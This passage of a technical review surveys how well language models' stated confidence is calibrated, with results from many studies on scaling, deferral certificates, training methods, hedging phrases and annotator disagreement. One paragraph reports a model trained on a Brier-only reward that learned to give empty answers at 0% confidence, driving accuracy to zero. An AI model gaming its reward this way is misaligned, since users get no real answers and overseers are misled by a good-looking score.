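Shen proved the ranking result and collected 25,168 predictions that show how much it matters. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.54 for every model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so their stated confidence was almost useless for finding mistakes. Greater accuracy did not always bring a higher AUROC. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge science questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.509. The best AUROC in the study was 0.655, for Qwen2.5-14B on the same questions.

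The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to this high confidence, not because they stated lower confidence when they were likely to be wrong.

### When no temperature can work

Temperature scaling has a further limit. Suppose that every stated confidence is above 50% but the model is right on fewer than half of the questions. Dividing positive log-odds by a temperature keeps them positive, so every corrected confidence is still above 50%, and so is their average. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which gives

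ECE ≥ mean corrected confidence − accuracy > 0.5 − accuracy.

Raising the temperature brings the error closer to this floor but never below it. The table gives four of Shen's results.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Floor | ECE, stated | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC-Challenge | 25.5% | 0.245 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.276 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
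| Llama3.2-1B, TruthfulQA | 24.8% | 0.252 | 0.539 | 0.254 | 0.073 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 42.9% | 0.071 | 0.412 | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.495 |

In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature was 100, the highest Shen tried. Shen reports that all eight errors were within one percentage point of the floor, but based on the published accuracies, only five were that close and the other three were within about three points. Some gap is expected, since dividing the log-odds of a stated 99% by 100 gives 51.1%, not 50%.

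Platt scaling avoids the limit because its second parameter can move every confidence below 50%. It usually did much better on these models, though not in the last row. The same pattern appears in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*. When DeepSeek-R1-7B rated the emotional intensity of texts, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.464. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.398, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.020. The Brier score after temperature scaling was 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 the model would get by stating 50% every time.

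Even after Platt scaling, a user would learn that Gemma3-1B is right on about a quarter of the science questions, but not which ones it gets right.

### A certificate for deferring to a person

One use of confidence is to decide when a model should answer and when it should leave the question to a person. Shen designed a test, or certificate, for this decision. Given an error budget, such as 20%, it looks for a confidence threshold above which the model's error rate on future questions will stay within the budget.

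The error rate on the calibration set could be low by luck, so Shen used the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true error rate. If a threshold keeps n calibration answers and k of them are wrong, the bound is the true error rate at which a sample of n answers would contain k or fewer mistakes with probability δ. With δ = 5%, the true error rate exceeds the bound in at most 5% of calibration sets.

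Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so Shen divided the 5% by the number of candidates. Shen then certified the lowest threshold whose bound was within the budget. If no threshold qualifies, the model defers every question.

This test is strict with only 200 calibration answers. With 20 candidate thresholds and a 20% budget, a threshold that keeps all 200 answers passes only if at most 24 are wrong, an observed error rate of 12%. A threshold that keeps only 100 answers can have at most nine mistakes, or 9%, because a smaller sample is weaker evidence. With a 10% budget, a threshold that keeps all 200 answers can have at most eight mistakes, or 4%.

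Few of the models were that accurate, and for most of them, keeping only the most confident answers did not reduce the error rate. Three of the 22 combinations passed at 20%, and none at 10%.

| Certified at a 20% budget | Share of test questions answered | Error rate on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

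The threshold made a large difference only in the last case. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 21.5% of all TruthfulQA test questions, and deferring more than half of the questions lowered the error rate to 14.2%. On one deferred question, about the law on domestic violence, the model gave a wrong answer and stated 90% confidence. Platt scaling lowered that to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%.

A model can be refused even when it is safe at the chosen budget. Gemma3-12B was refused on the science questions, although its error rate on the test set was only 10.8%. To pass, it had to make no more than about 24 mistakes on the calibration set, and a model with a 10.8% error rate would fairly often make more than that by chance.

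Platt scaling leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same sets of answers would have passed the certificate if Shen had used the original numbers. This is also why Shen could use the same 200 answers both to fit the map and to choose the threshold. The argument does not cover isotonic regression, which uses the labels to decide which confidence levels to merge.

### Maps that fail on other questions

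The certificate holds only if future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set. To test a change in distribution, Shen chose thresholds for a 20% budget on the science questions and used them on TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

Fitting a separate temperature for each set of questions helped in one case. It cut Gemma3-12B's excess over the budget from 12.6 points to 0.9, although the model then answered only 34.8% of the questions. Llama3.1-8B stayed about 30 points over budget because its confidence hardly separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA.

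A map fitted on one source of questions can also fail on similar questions from another source. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) collected models' stated probabilities for future events. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket, then applied the maps to questions from Kalshi. Both maps made calibration worse. For Qwen3-32B, the ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.148 with Platt scaling and to 0.141 with isotonic regression.

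In other studies, corrections did transfer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt maps fitted on any one of three datasets improved calibration on the other two, as part of a system that expresses confidence in words. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a correction for uncertainty scores on one set of trivia or science questions and tested it on another. ECE fell by 13.9 percentage points on average, but the gains were smaller when one of the sets covered obscure people and things.

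These results are compatible. If a model is badly overconfident on both sets of questions, a map fitted to either set moves its stated confidence in the right direction on the other. But the same map can easily make calibration worse if the model's confidence on the new questions is already close to its accuracy.

The right correction can even change while a model works on one question. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) had three models answer questions that require several facts, first with no documents and then after each of three retrievals, and state their confidence each time. An isotonic map fitted to the answers given before any retrieval improved calibration after one and two retrievals. After three, the mapped confidences were less well calibrated than the original ones for all three models. The documents had made the models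 much more accurate, so the map was probably lowering their confidence too far.

Chhikara also used the confidence to control the system. The system answered if its confidence was at least 70%, and otherwise retrieved more documents, up to three times. With the map, the answers it gave were more accurate for every model and dataset, by 16 to 41 percentage points, but it gave fewer answers and retrieved more often. On MuSiQue, the harder of the two datasets, the share of all questions that Mistral Small 4 answered correctly fell from 15.9% to 3.3%, while the average number of retrievals rose from 0.26 to 2.92. Chhikara recommends a separate estimate of whether another search would improve the answer, because calibrated confidence only estimates whether the current answer is right.

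### Errors that cancel across groups

Chhikara fitted one map to HotpotQA and MuSiQue together. If confidence is calibrated, at least 70% of the answers the system gives at a 70% threshold should be right. With Mistral, the figure was 83.1% on HotpotQA, the easier dataset, but only 45.5% on MuSiQue. Without documents, Mistral was right on 39.1% of the HotpotQA questions and 10.6% of the MuSiQue questions, so a map that suited the mixture would probably have given confidence that was too high on MuSiQue.

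*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is underconfident about the capitals of American states and overconfident about citations to academic papers. Suppose a map assigns 70% confidence to 50 answers of each kind, and 48 of the capitals and 22 of the citations are right. The confidence is perfectly calibrated on average, since 70 of the 100 answers are right, but it is 26 percentage points too low for the capitals and 26 too high for the citations.

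Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that rules this out. We first choose a collection of groups, which may overlap. For every group and every confidence level p, the average of

y − c, over the answers in the group with c = p,

must be zero. In practice some error is allowed. Detommaso and colleagues take the average squared gap within each group, multiply it by the group's share of all answers, and require the result to be below a small number α.

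Their basic algorithm rounds the confidences to a grid and then repeats one step. It finds the combination of group and confidence level where the squared gap, multiplied by the share of answers affected, is largest. It adds the gap to the confidence of those answers and rounds again. Apart from rounding, each step lowers the Brier score by exactly that product. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, and it takes fewer than 4/α² steps.

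In the example, one step raises the confidence for the capitals to 96% and another lowers it for the citations to 44%. The Brier score falls from 0.210 to 0.142. Because the correction now depends on the question as well as the stated number, the AUROC on these answers rises from 0.50 to 0.81, which no monotone map could achieve.

The method needs groups of questions that the model answers with different accuracy. Detommaso and colleagues formed these groups by clustering questions by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The method can start from any score between 0 and 1, including a stated confidence.

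The main drawback of multicalibration is that it needs many labelled answers. If we divide 200 of them among ten groups and five confidence levels, each combination has four on average, far too few to estimate the gap between confidence and accuracy. To reduce overfitting, Detommaso and colleagues correct all the answers in a group that are above or below a given confidence, instead of those at one exact level. Even then, multicalibration doesn't ensure that confidence is calibrated within a group that nobody defined.

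### Training a model to state better numbers

The remaining methods change the confidence itself or add information to it. Most can be compared by AUROC as well as ECE. A recalibration map can often fix the ECE easily, so a higher AUROC is better evidence than a lower ECE that a method has added something a map could not.

*ConfTuner*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), trains the model directly on the number it writes. The model answers a question, and the method reads the probability qᵢ that it assigns to each possible confidence i, from 0 to N. On a percentage scale, N is 100. The loss is the average Brier score over all these numbers:

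loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is a weighted average of (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p). It is lowest when all the weight is on the value i/N closest to p. Training therefore needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer, not a target confidence or repeated sampling.

Li and colleagues trained three open models on HotpotQA and tested them on five datasets. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with percentages and the other two with a scale from 0 to 9. For Llama, the average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 and the AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. The method needed 2,000 training questions and took four minutes on four GPUs. It worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B, whose average ECE fell from 0.378 to 0.287.

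The results may be uneven partly because the loss gives a weak training signal to numbers the model rarely uses. Its gradient for each number is proportional to qᵢ, as in Wang and colleagues' analysis of reinforcement learning. ConfTuner does avoid sampling noise, since it calculates the loss for all the numbers at once.

The training slightly reduced accuracy. Llama's fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, a set of questions with implicit reasoning steps. Calibration also depended on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained on school mathematics instead, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231 rather than 0.041. They did not compare ConfTuner with a recalibration map, so the gain in AUROC is the clearer sign of its value.

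The method requires access to a model's weights, but Li and colleagues partly avoided this requirement by training Llama to state a confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Llama's average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.628 instead of 0.595.

Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model's answers and stated confidence together, with a joint score for both as the reward. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, reasons about a question, answers it, analyzes in writing what could be wrong with the answer, and then states a confidence. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. To vary the uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

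| Training and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Joint score, HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Correctness reward, six other datasets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Joint score, six other datasets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The joint score greatly improved both measures with almost no loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model of the same size to judge the first model's answers, which is a stronger comparison. This classifier nearly matched the joint score on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. It was clearly worse on the other datasets, but on mathematics it separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

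The analysis lengthened the average HotpotQA reply from 92 tokens to 249. Without the analysis, the trained model used 113 tokens and had an ECE of only 0.09, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

Damani and colleagues also tried to improve the analyses on mathematics by first training the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Adding an instruction to the prompt raised accuracy back up to 49.8%.

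The experiments also confirm that the reward has to include correctness. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only a low Brier score, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Replacing the Brier score in the joint reward with the log score caused the same collapse in a simple guessing game but not on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, so the flaw in the log score does not always appear in practice.

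It is less certain that this training improves discrimination in newer models. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the joint score, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise, and the model kept choosing among a few high numbers. In Damani and colleagues' own test of Qwen3-8B, the AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA but from 0.59 to 0.71 elsewhere. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the joint score and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

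### Comparing an answer with its alternatives

On unfamiliar datasets, Damani and colleagues' trained model still gave contradictory answers high confidences that added up to more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this kind of inconsistency to correct the confidence. They suggest that a model tends to accept any claim in its prompt when it knows little about the subject. For example, it might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

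Their method, DINCO, has the model produce several alternative answers and asks for its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

corrected confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ),

where c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and cᵢ the confidence in alternative i. With the two birth years, 60% becomes 0.6 / 1.2 = 50%. The weights wᵢ prevent double counting. They come from a separate model that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another, and they are low for alternatives that repeat each other or agree with the original answer. Finally, DINCO averages the result with the answer's self-consistency.

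Most of the tests measured confidence by the probability of the token "Yes" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct, rather than by a number the model stated. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, DINCO lowered the ECE from 0.240 to 0.097 and raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879, using five alternatives and five repeated samples. Self-consistency alone did not match DINCO even with 100 samples.

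The results with stated numbers were weaker. On SimpleQA, this version of DINCO gave GPT-4.1 an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.605. Self-consistency had a higher ECE, 0.220, but a much better AUROC, 0.750. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. A user who can see only a model's text might therefore find mistakes more easily by repeating the question.

DINCO needs no labelled answers, but it uses about ten model calls per question and depends on the separate model for its weights. Without the weights, the AUROC on the trivia questions fell from 0.879 to 0.810. If a model gives high confidence to a misconception and almost none to any alternative, the total stays near 100%, so dividing by it barely changes the model's confidence in the misconception.

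### A calibrator that reads the question

Dai and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a small one to correct its forecasts. Their calibrator, based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, takes as input a forecasting question and the probability another model has stated. It can therefore correct two forecasts of 70% differently, which a recalibration map cannot do.

The calibrator outputs a mixture of five Beta distributions, which are curves over probabilities from 0 to 1. The mixture's average is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain that forecast is. Training on outcomes with the log score determines only the average. For example, Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both average 60%, but the second is much narrower. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the mixture to match the spread of human forecasts for each question. For Polymarket, which has no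 individual forecasts, they used the spread of the market price over time.

They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 later ones. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts. Here the AUROC measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that did not.

| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
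| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |

The two maps achieved most of the improvement in the Brier score. The calibrator added a little more and also improved the ranking, but it required thousands of resolved questions and human forecasts for each one. The comparison may slightly understate how well Platt scaling works, because Dai and colleagues applied it to the probability instead of the logit.

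The calibrator depends on the original forecast. When it received only the question, its Brier score was 0.140 and its AUROC was 0.650. The human forecasts were far better, with a Brier score of 0.061.

On the Kalshi questions, where both maps had worsened Qwen3-32B's calibration, the calibrator reduced the ECE from 0.097 to 0.059. The AUROC rose only from 0.651 to 0.658, so nearly all of the benefit on the new platform was in calibration.

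## How is confidence calibrated when it is given in words?

Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words, such as "probably" or "I'm fairly sure", rather than in numbers. These phrases can be miscalibrated too, but we have to decide what probability each phrase stands for before we can measure the error.

### Why "likely" has no single value

A phrase such as "high confidence" usually means a range of probabilities to a reader, perhaps 80% to 100%, and the range varies from reader to reader. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 142 radiologists about the phrases in their reports. For "possibly", 17.6% chose a probability of 10–25%, 16.9% chose 25–75%, and a few chose below 5% or above 75%.

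An average can hide disagreement among readers about what a word means. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes older studies in which some readers put "possible" near zero and others near 50%. The human average for the word is about 37%, which fits neither group.

Wang, Lam and colleagues therefore represent each phrase by a Beta distribution, the same kind of curve that Dai and colleagues used for forecasts. If the survey answers for a phrase have mean m and variance v, the fitted curve is Beta(α, β) with

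α = mk, β = (1 − m)k, where k = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

Suppose the answers for "likely" average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then k = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20, and Beta(14, 6) represents the phrase. A larger k gives a narrower curve. Wang, Lam and colleagues suggest Beta(2, 2) for "maybe", which averages 50% with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. "Exactly equal probability" would have the same average but a much narrower curve.

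### A calibration error for phrases

The ordinary ECE puts each answer in one bin. In the generalised version, each answer contributes to several bins, and its weight in a bin is the share of its phrase's curve that lies there. If w is the weight of an answer in bin b and y is its label, coded 1 or 0 as before, then

accuracy_b = Σ wy / Σ w.

The bin's confidence is a weighted average computed the same way, and the gap between the bin's accuracy and confidence is weighted by the bin's share of the total weight. If every curve shrinks to a single point, this measure equals the ordinary ECE.

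Suppose a model says "maybe" on all 100 of its answers and is right on 50.

| Bin | Weight | Confidence in bin | Accuracy | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.104 | 13.1% | 50% | 0.038 |
| 20–40% | 0.248 | 30.6% | 50% | 0.048 |
| 40–60% | 0.296 | 50.0% | 50% | 0 |
| 60–80% | 0.248 | 69.4% | 50% | 0.048 |
| 80–100% | 0.104 | 86.9% | 50% | 0.038 |
| All | 1 | | | 0.173 |

Every answer is spread over the bins in the same way, so the accuracy is 50% in every bin. The error is 0.173 even though the model could hardly have used "maybe" better. The generalised ECE therefore penalises vague phrases as well as miscalibrated ones.

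The generalised ECE can also miss a calibration error. For example, "doubtful" could be Beta(1, 2), with an average of 33%, and "likely" could be Beta(2, 1), with an average of 67%. If a model uses each phrase for half of its answers, and every "doubtful" answer is wrong and every "likely" answer is right, the generalised ECE is zero. Replacing each phrase with its average would give an ordinary ECE of 0.33. The two measures are therefore not comparable. The generalised ECE is safest for comparing models that use the same phrases with the same curves. Its main practical advantage is that the number of bins has little effect on the result, because the curves already smooth the data.

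### Replacing one phrase with another

The recalibration maps for stated numbers cannot be applied directly to phrases. A map could change the distribution for "maybe" from Beta(2, 2) to Beta(2, 2.2), but no English phrase has exactly that meaning. Wang, Lam and colleagues instead learn which phrases to replace with which others, and how often.

They use optimal transport, a method for moving quantities between two sets of places at the lowest total cost. Here the quantities are shares of answers and the places are phrases. If phrase k makes up a share a_k of the answers, the cost of replacing it with phrase l is

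C_kl = (ECE after the replacement − ECE now) / a_k.

The method then chooses the shares T_kl to move from phrase k to phrase l that minimize Σ T_kl C_kl. A penalty discourages large changes in how often each phrase occurs, since changing every "present" in a medical report to "maybe" would make the report much less informative. If T_kl / a_k is 0.3 for "likely" and "maybe", 30% of the uses of "likely" should become "maybe".

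Replacing a phrase in only some answers can correct average confidence without making either phrase more accurate. Suppose that "likely" means 70% on average, "maybe" means 50%, and the model is right on 64% of its "likely" answers. If the map changes 30% of those answers to "maybe", their average confidence falls to exactly 64%. But the map's only input is the phrase, so it has to choose the 30% at random, and both groups are still right 64% of the time. If we use the phrases' averages, the ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.084. Wang, Lam and colleagues chose a setting that makes such splits rare, which generally also gave better calibration.

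### Radiologists and language models

Wang, Lam and colleagues first applied the method to radiologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They collected 2,662 pairs of reports, each from a patient who had a chest X-ray and a more detailed CT scan within 12 hours. They treated the phrase in the X-ray report as the prediction and the CT report as the correct answer. A language model extracted the findings and phrases with 97% accuracy on X-ray reports and 91% on CT reports.

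The radiologists were generally underconfident when they used phrases like "possibly" and overconfident when they used phrases like "likely". They were also underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), which is common, and overconfident about infection, which is harder to identify. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the map replaced "present" and "likely" with "may". On held-out reports, such replacements lowered both the Brier score and the calibration error among findings not stated with complete certainty. The researchers changed the phrases by computer, so it is unknown whether radiologists would accept the advice or could follow it while dictating.

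Wang, Lam and colleagues had each language model choose one of 12 phrases to describe its confidence in an answer. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA. The table shows ordinary ECE, with each phrase replaced by its average.

| Model and questions | Stated number | Phrase | Phrase, Platt scaling | Phrase, transport map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
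| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SciQ | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SciQ | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TruthfulQA | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, TruthfulQA | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The transport map did about as well as Platt scaling, and its output is still a phrase. It helped most where the phrases were badly calibrated but slightly raised the error in the two cases that were already well calibrated.

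The phrases were better calibrated than the stated numbers from the start, but this result depends on what the phrases are taken to mean. GPT-4o had supplied both the 12 phrases and their curves. When Wang, Lam and colleagues instead used phrases and curves from a survey of 123 people, GPT-4o's calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on SciQ and from 0.26 to 0.37 on TruthfulQA. The other two models showed the same pattern. The two lists contain different phrases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the meanings. Still, the higher figures are more relevant to a person reading the answer, who would interpret the phrases by their human meanings.

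Words can also be worse than numbers at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 mini to hedge when it was uncertain. On the trivia set PopQA, its wording had an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.791 for its stated numbers, although the wording was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.231 compared with 0.327.

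### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

A long answer contains many claims, so no single expression of confidence covers it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed judging such a text by the forecasts readers make from it. A reader sees the text, then gives a probability for each possible answer to a related question. The text's author, human or model, is calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

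This definition makes it possible to train a model with a proper scoring rule. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that helped a simulated reader make forecasts with a good log score. People who read its paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a model trained only for factual accuracy, and their answers were at least as accurate. However, many of the trained model's confidence statements were percentages, so the experiment provides less evidence about vaguer words.

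### Rewriting the answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also uses readers' perception of confidence, but corrects an answer after the model has written it. It fits a Beta distribution to the confidence they perceive in the whole reply, since a sentence may contain several hedges that affect one another. The readers in its experiments are three language models that each rate a reply three times.

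It also proposes a measure of how much the truth would surprise these readers, called Faithfulness Divergence. Once we know whether the answer was right, we update Beta(α, β) to Beta(α + 1, β) if it was and to Beta(α, β + 1) if it was not. The measure is

(α + β) · KL(updated ‖ original),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the updated curve is from the original. The factor α + β is larger when readers agree more closely. Suppose that readers perceive 80% confidence on average and the answer is wrong. The surprise is 1.90 if they agree closely, with Beta(16, 4), and 1.63 if they agree loosely, with Beta(4, 1). If the answer is right, it is about 0.12 in both cases.

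The paper notes that this is not a proper scoring rule, and the formula shows why it would be a poor training target. When readers agree almost perfectly on a confidence m, the surprise is close to m / (2(1 − m)) for a wrong answer and (1 − m) / (2m) for a right one. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the expected surprise is 0.5 if the wording conveys 80% but only 0.4 if it conveys 67%. A reply so ambiguous that readers did not agree at all on its confidence would score close to zero whether it was right or wrong.

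The correction has three steps:

1. Platt scaling corrects the average of the curve and leaves α + β unchanged. If it lowers an average of 80% to 60%, Beta(16, 4) becomes Beta(12, 8).
2. A search through a list of hedging phrases, each with its own curve, finds the five that best match the corrected curve. The three model readers supplied these curves earlier by rating sentences such as "The neighbour is home" with each phrase added.
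3. Another language model rewrites the reply using the five phrases as a guide.

The first step can also start from other signals, such as how many of 20 sampled answers agree in meaning. The table shows the generalised ECE of the wording, averaged over five open models.

| Questions | Original | Model told to hedge | Rewritten from the wording | Rewritten from repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
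| MMLU | 0.206 | 0.180 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.369 | 0.347 | 0.223 | 0.203 |

Asking a model to hedge made little difference on average, while rewriting based on repeated samples roughly halved the error. Only the samples clearly improved discrimination. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using samples raised the AUROC from 0.513 to 0.636, while using the original wording raised it only to 0.533. Platt scaling does not change the ranking given by the original wording.

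Some results got worse. When GPT-OSS-20B's MMLU answers were rewritten from their own wording, the surprise measure rose from 0.579 to 1.118, although the generalised ECE fell slightly.

The test's main weakness is that the same models rated the phrases and judged the rewritten replies. Their ratings follow human ones closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85 on a dataset by Tao and colleagues. But that dataset contains little of the disagreement between readers that the curves are supposed to represent. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings and kept only the 12,762 within one standard deviation of the average for their most reliable raters.

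### Do surveyed meanings carry over?

All these methods assume that the eventual audience will interpret the phrases the same way as the people or models that rated them. The survey for the radiology reports covered radiologists, but other doctors and patients also read the reports and may interpret "possibly" differently.

Meanings also differ between languages. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had speakers of seven languages give a lower and an upper probability for hedged answers in their own language. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers to convey four levels of certainty. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain answers higher probabilities than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain ones lower probabilities. Each language had only seven to ten raters, and the phrases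 may have differed in strength. Even so, it would be risky to translate an English table of phrases and assume the numbers still apply.

Language models seem to interpret expressions of probability much as people do. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but assigned somewhat higher probabilities to most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people.

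Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fitted a value to each confidence phrase from how often GPT-4o was right when it used that phrase on SciQ. The value for "very likely" was 35.5%, against 85.3% in human surveys, and for "almost certain" it was 67.7%, against 92%. They conclude that values from human surveys do not transfer directly to models. But the fitted values measure GPT-4o's accuracy rather than the meaning of each phrase, so they may show only that it was overconfident in words. Some are also implausible, such as 0% for "likely", which probably rests on very few answers.

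*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) asked ten models how certain a speaker was about a statement. Seven interpreted uncertainty phrases much as people do, but the truth of the statement affected their readings much more than it affected people's. They tended to rate the speaker as more confident when the statement agreed with their own knowledge. This is a problem for *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, because its model readers learned the phrases on statements nobody could check and then judged answers to factual questions. The prompt instructed them to ignore their own knowledge. If they did not fully do so, they would have read more confidence into right answers than the wording alone conveyed, and the results would overstate how informative the rewritten text is to a person who does not know the answer.

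## What should confidence match when people disagree about the answer?

Suppose that 70 out of 100 people judge a comment offensive, and a model agrees with them. The model's best confidence is 100% if it is scored against the majority's answer, and 70% if it is scored against the answer of one person picked at random. These values minimize the Brier score, which for a stated confidence c is (1 − c)² in the first case and averages (c − 0.7)² + 0.21 in the second.

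A model may also be unsure which side the majority is on. If it gives a 90% chance that most people would say yes, then 90% is the right confidence in the majority label. That 90% doesn't measure the size of the majority, and the vote could be 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

### The case against majority labels

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) object to scoring confidence against majority labels on questions where people disagree. They imagine an "oracle" classifier whose probabilities exactly match the share of annotators who chose each answer. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, so it is underconfident as measured by ECE. It could lower its ECE only by overstating how much people agree.

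To measure the effect, they used ChaosNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators read a context and a statement, then mark the statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. ChaosNLI contains 100 new judgements for each of 4,645 items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. For the context "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the statement "The woman is sewing", 35 annotators marked the statement correct, 34 incorrect and 31 neither.

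On about a third of ChaosNLI, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, which means that the majority label received 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a small language model that Baan, Aziz and colleagues trained as a classifier, had an ECE of 0.14, although it picked the majority label 74% of the time. By this measure, the classifier looked better calibrated than the oracle, even though the oracle matches the human judgements perfectly.

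If the goal is to predict the winner of a vote, the oracle is underconfident, because it always picks the winner. The objection is to using that goal on questions where the size of the majority matters.

### Comparing probabilities with annotator shares

Baan, Aziz and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with the annotators one item at a time. Let f_k be the model's probability for label k and π_k the share of annotators who chose it.

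- The entropy error is H(f) − H(π), where H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k is large when the probability is spread out. A negative value means that the model is more decisive than the annotators.
- The distribution error is ½ Σ |f_k − π_k|, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the annotators do.

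Suppose annotators split 70%, 20% and 10% over three labels, and the model gives 90%, 7% and 3%. The ranking is right, the entropy error is −0.42 and the distribution error is 0.20. A model that gave 10%, 20% and 70% would have an entropy error of zero, because these are the annotators' percentages in a different order, but its distribution error would be 0.60.

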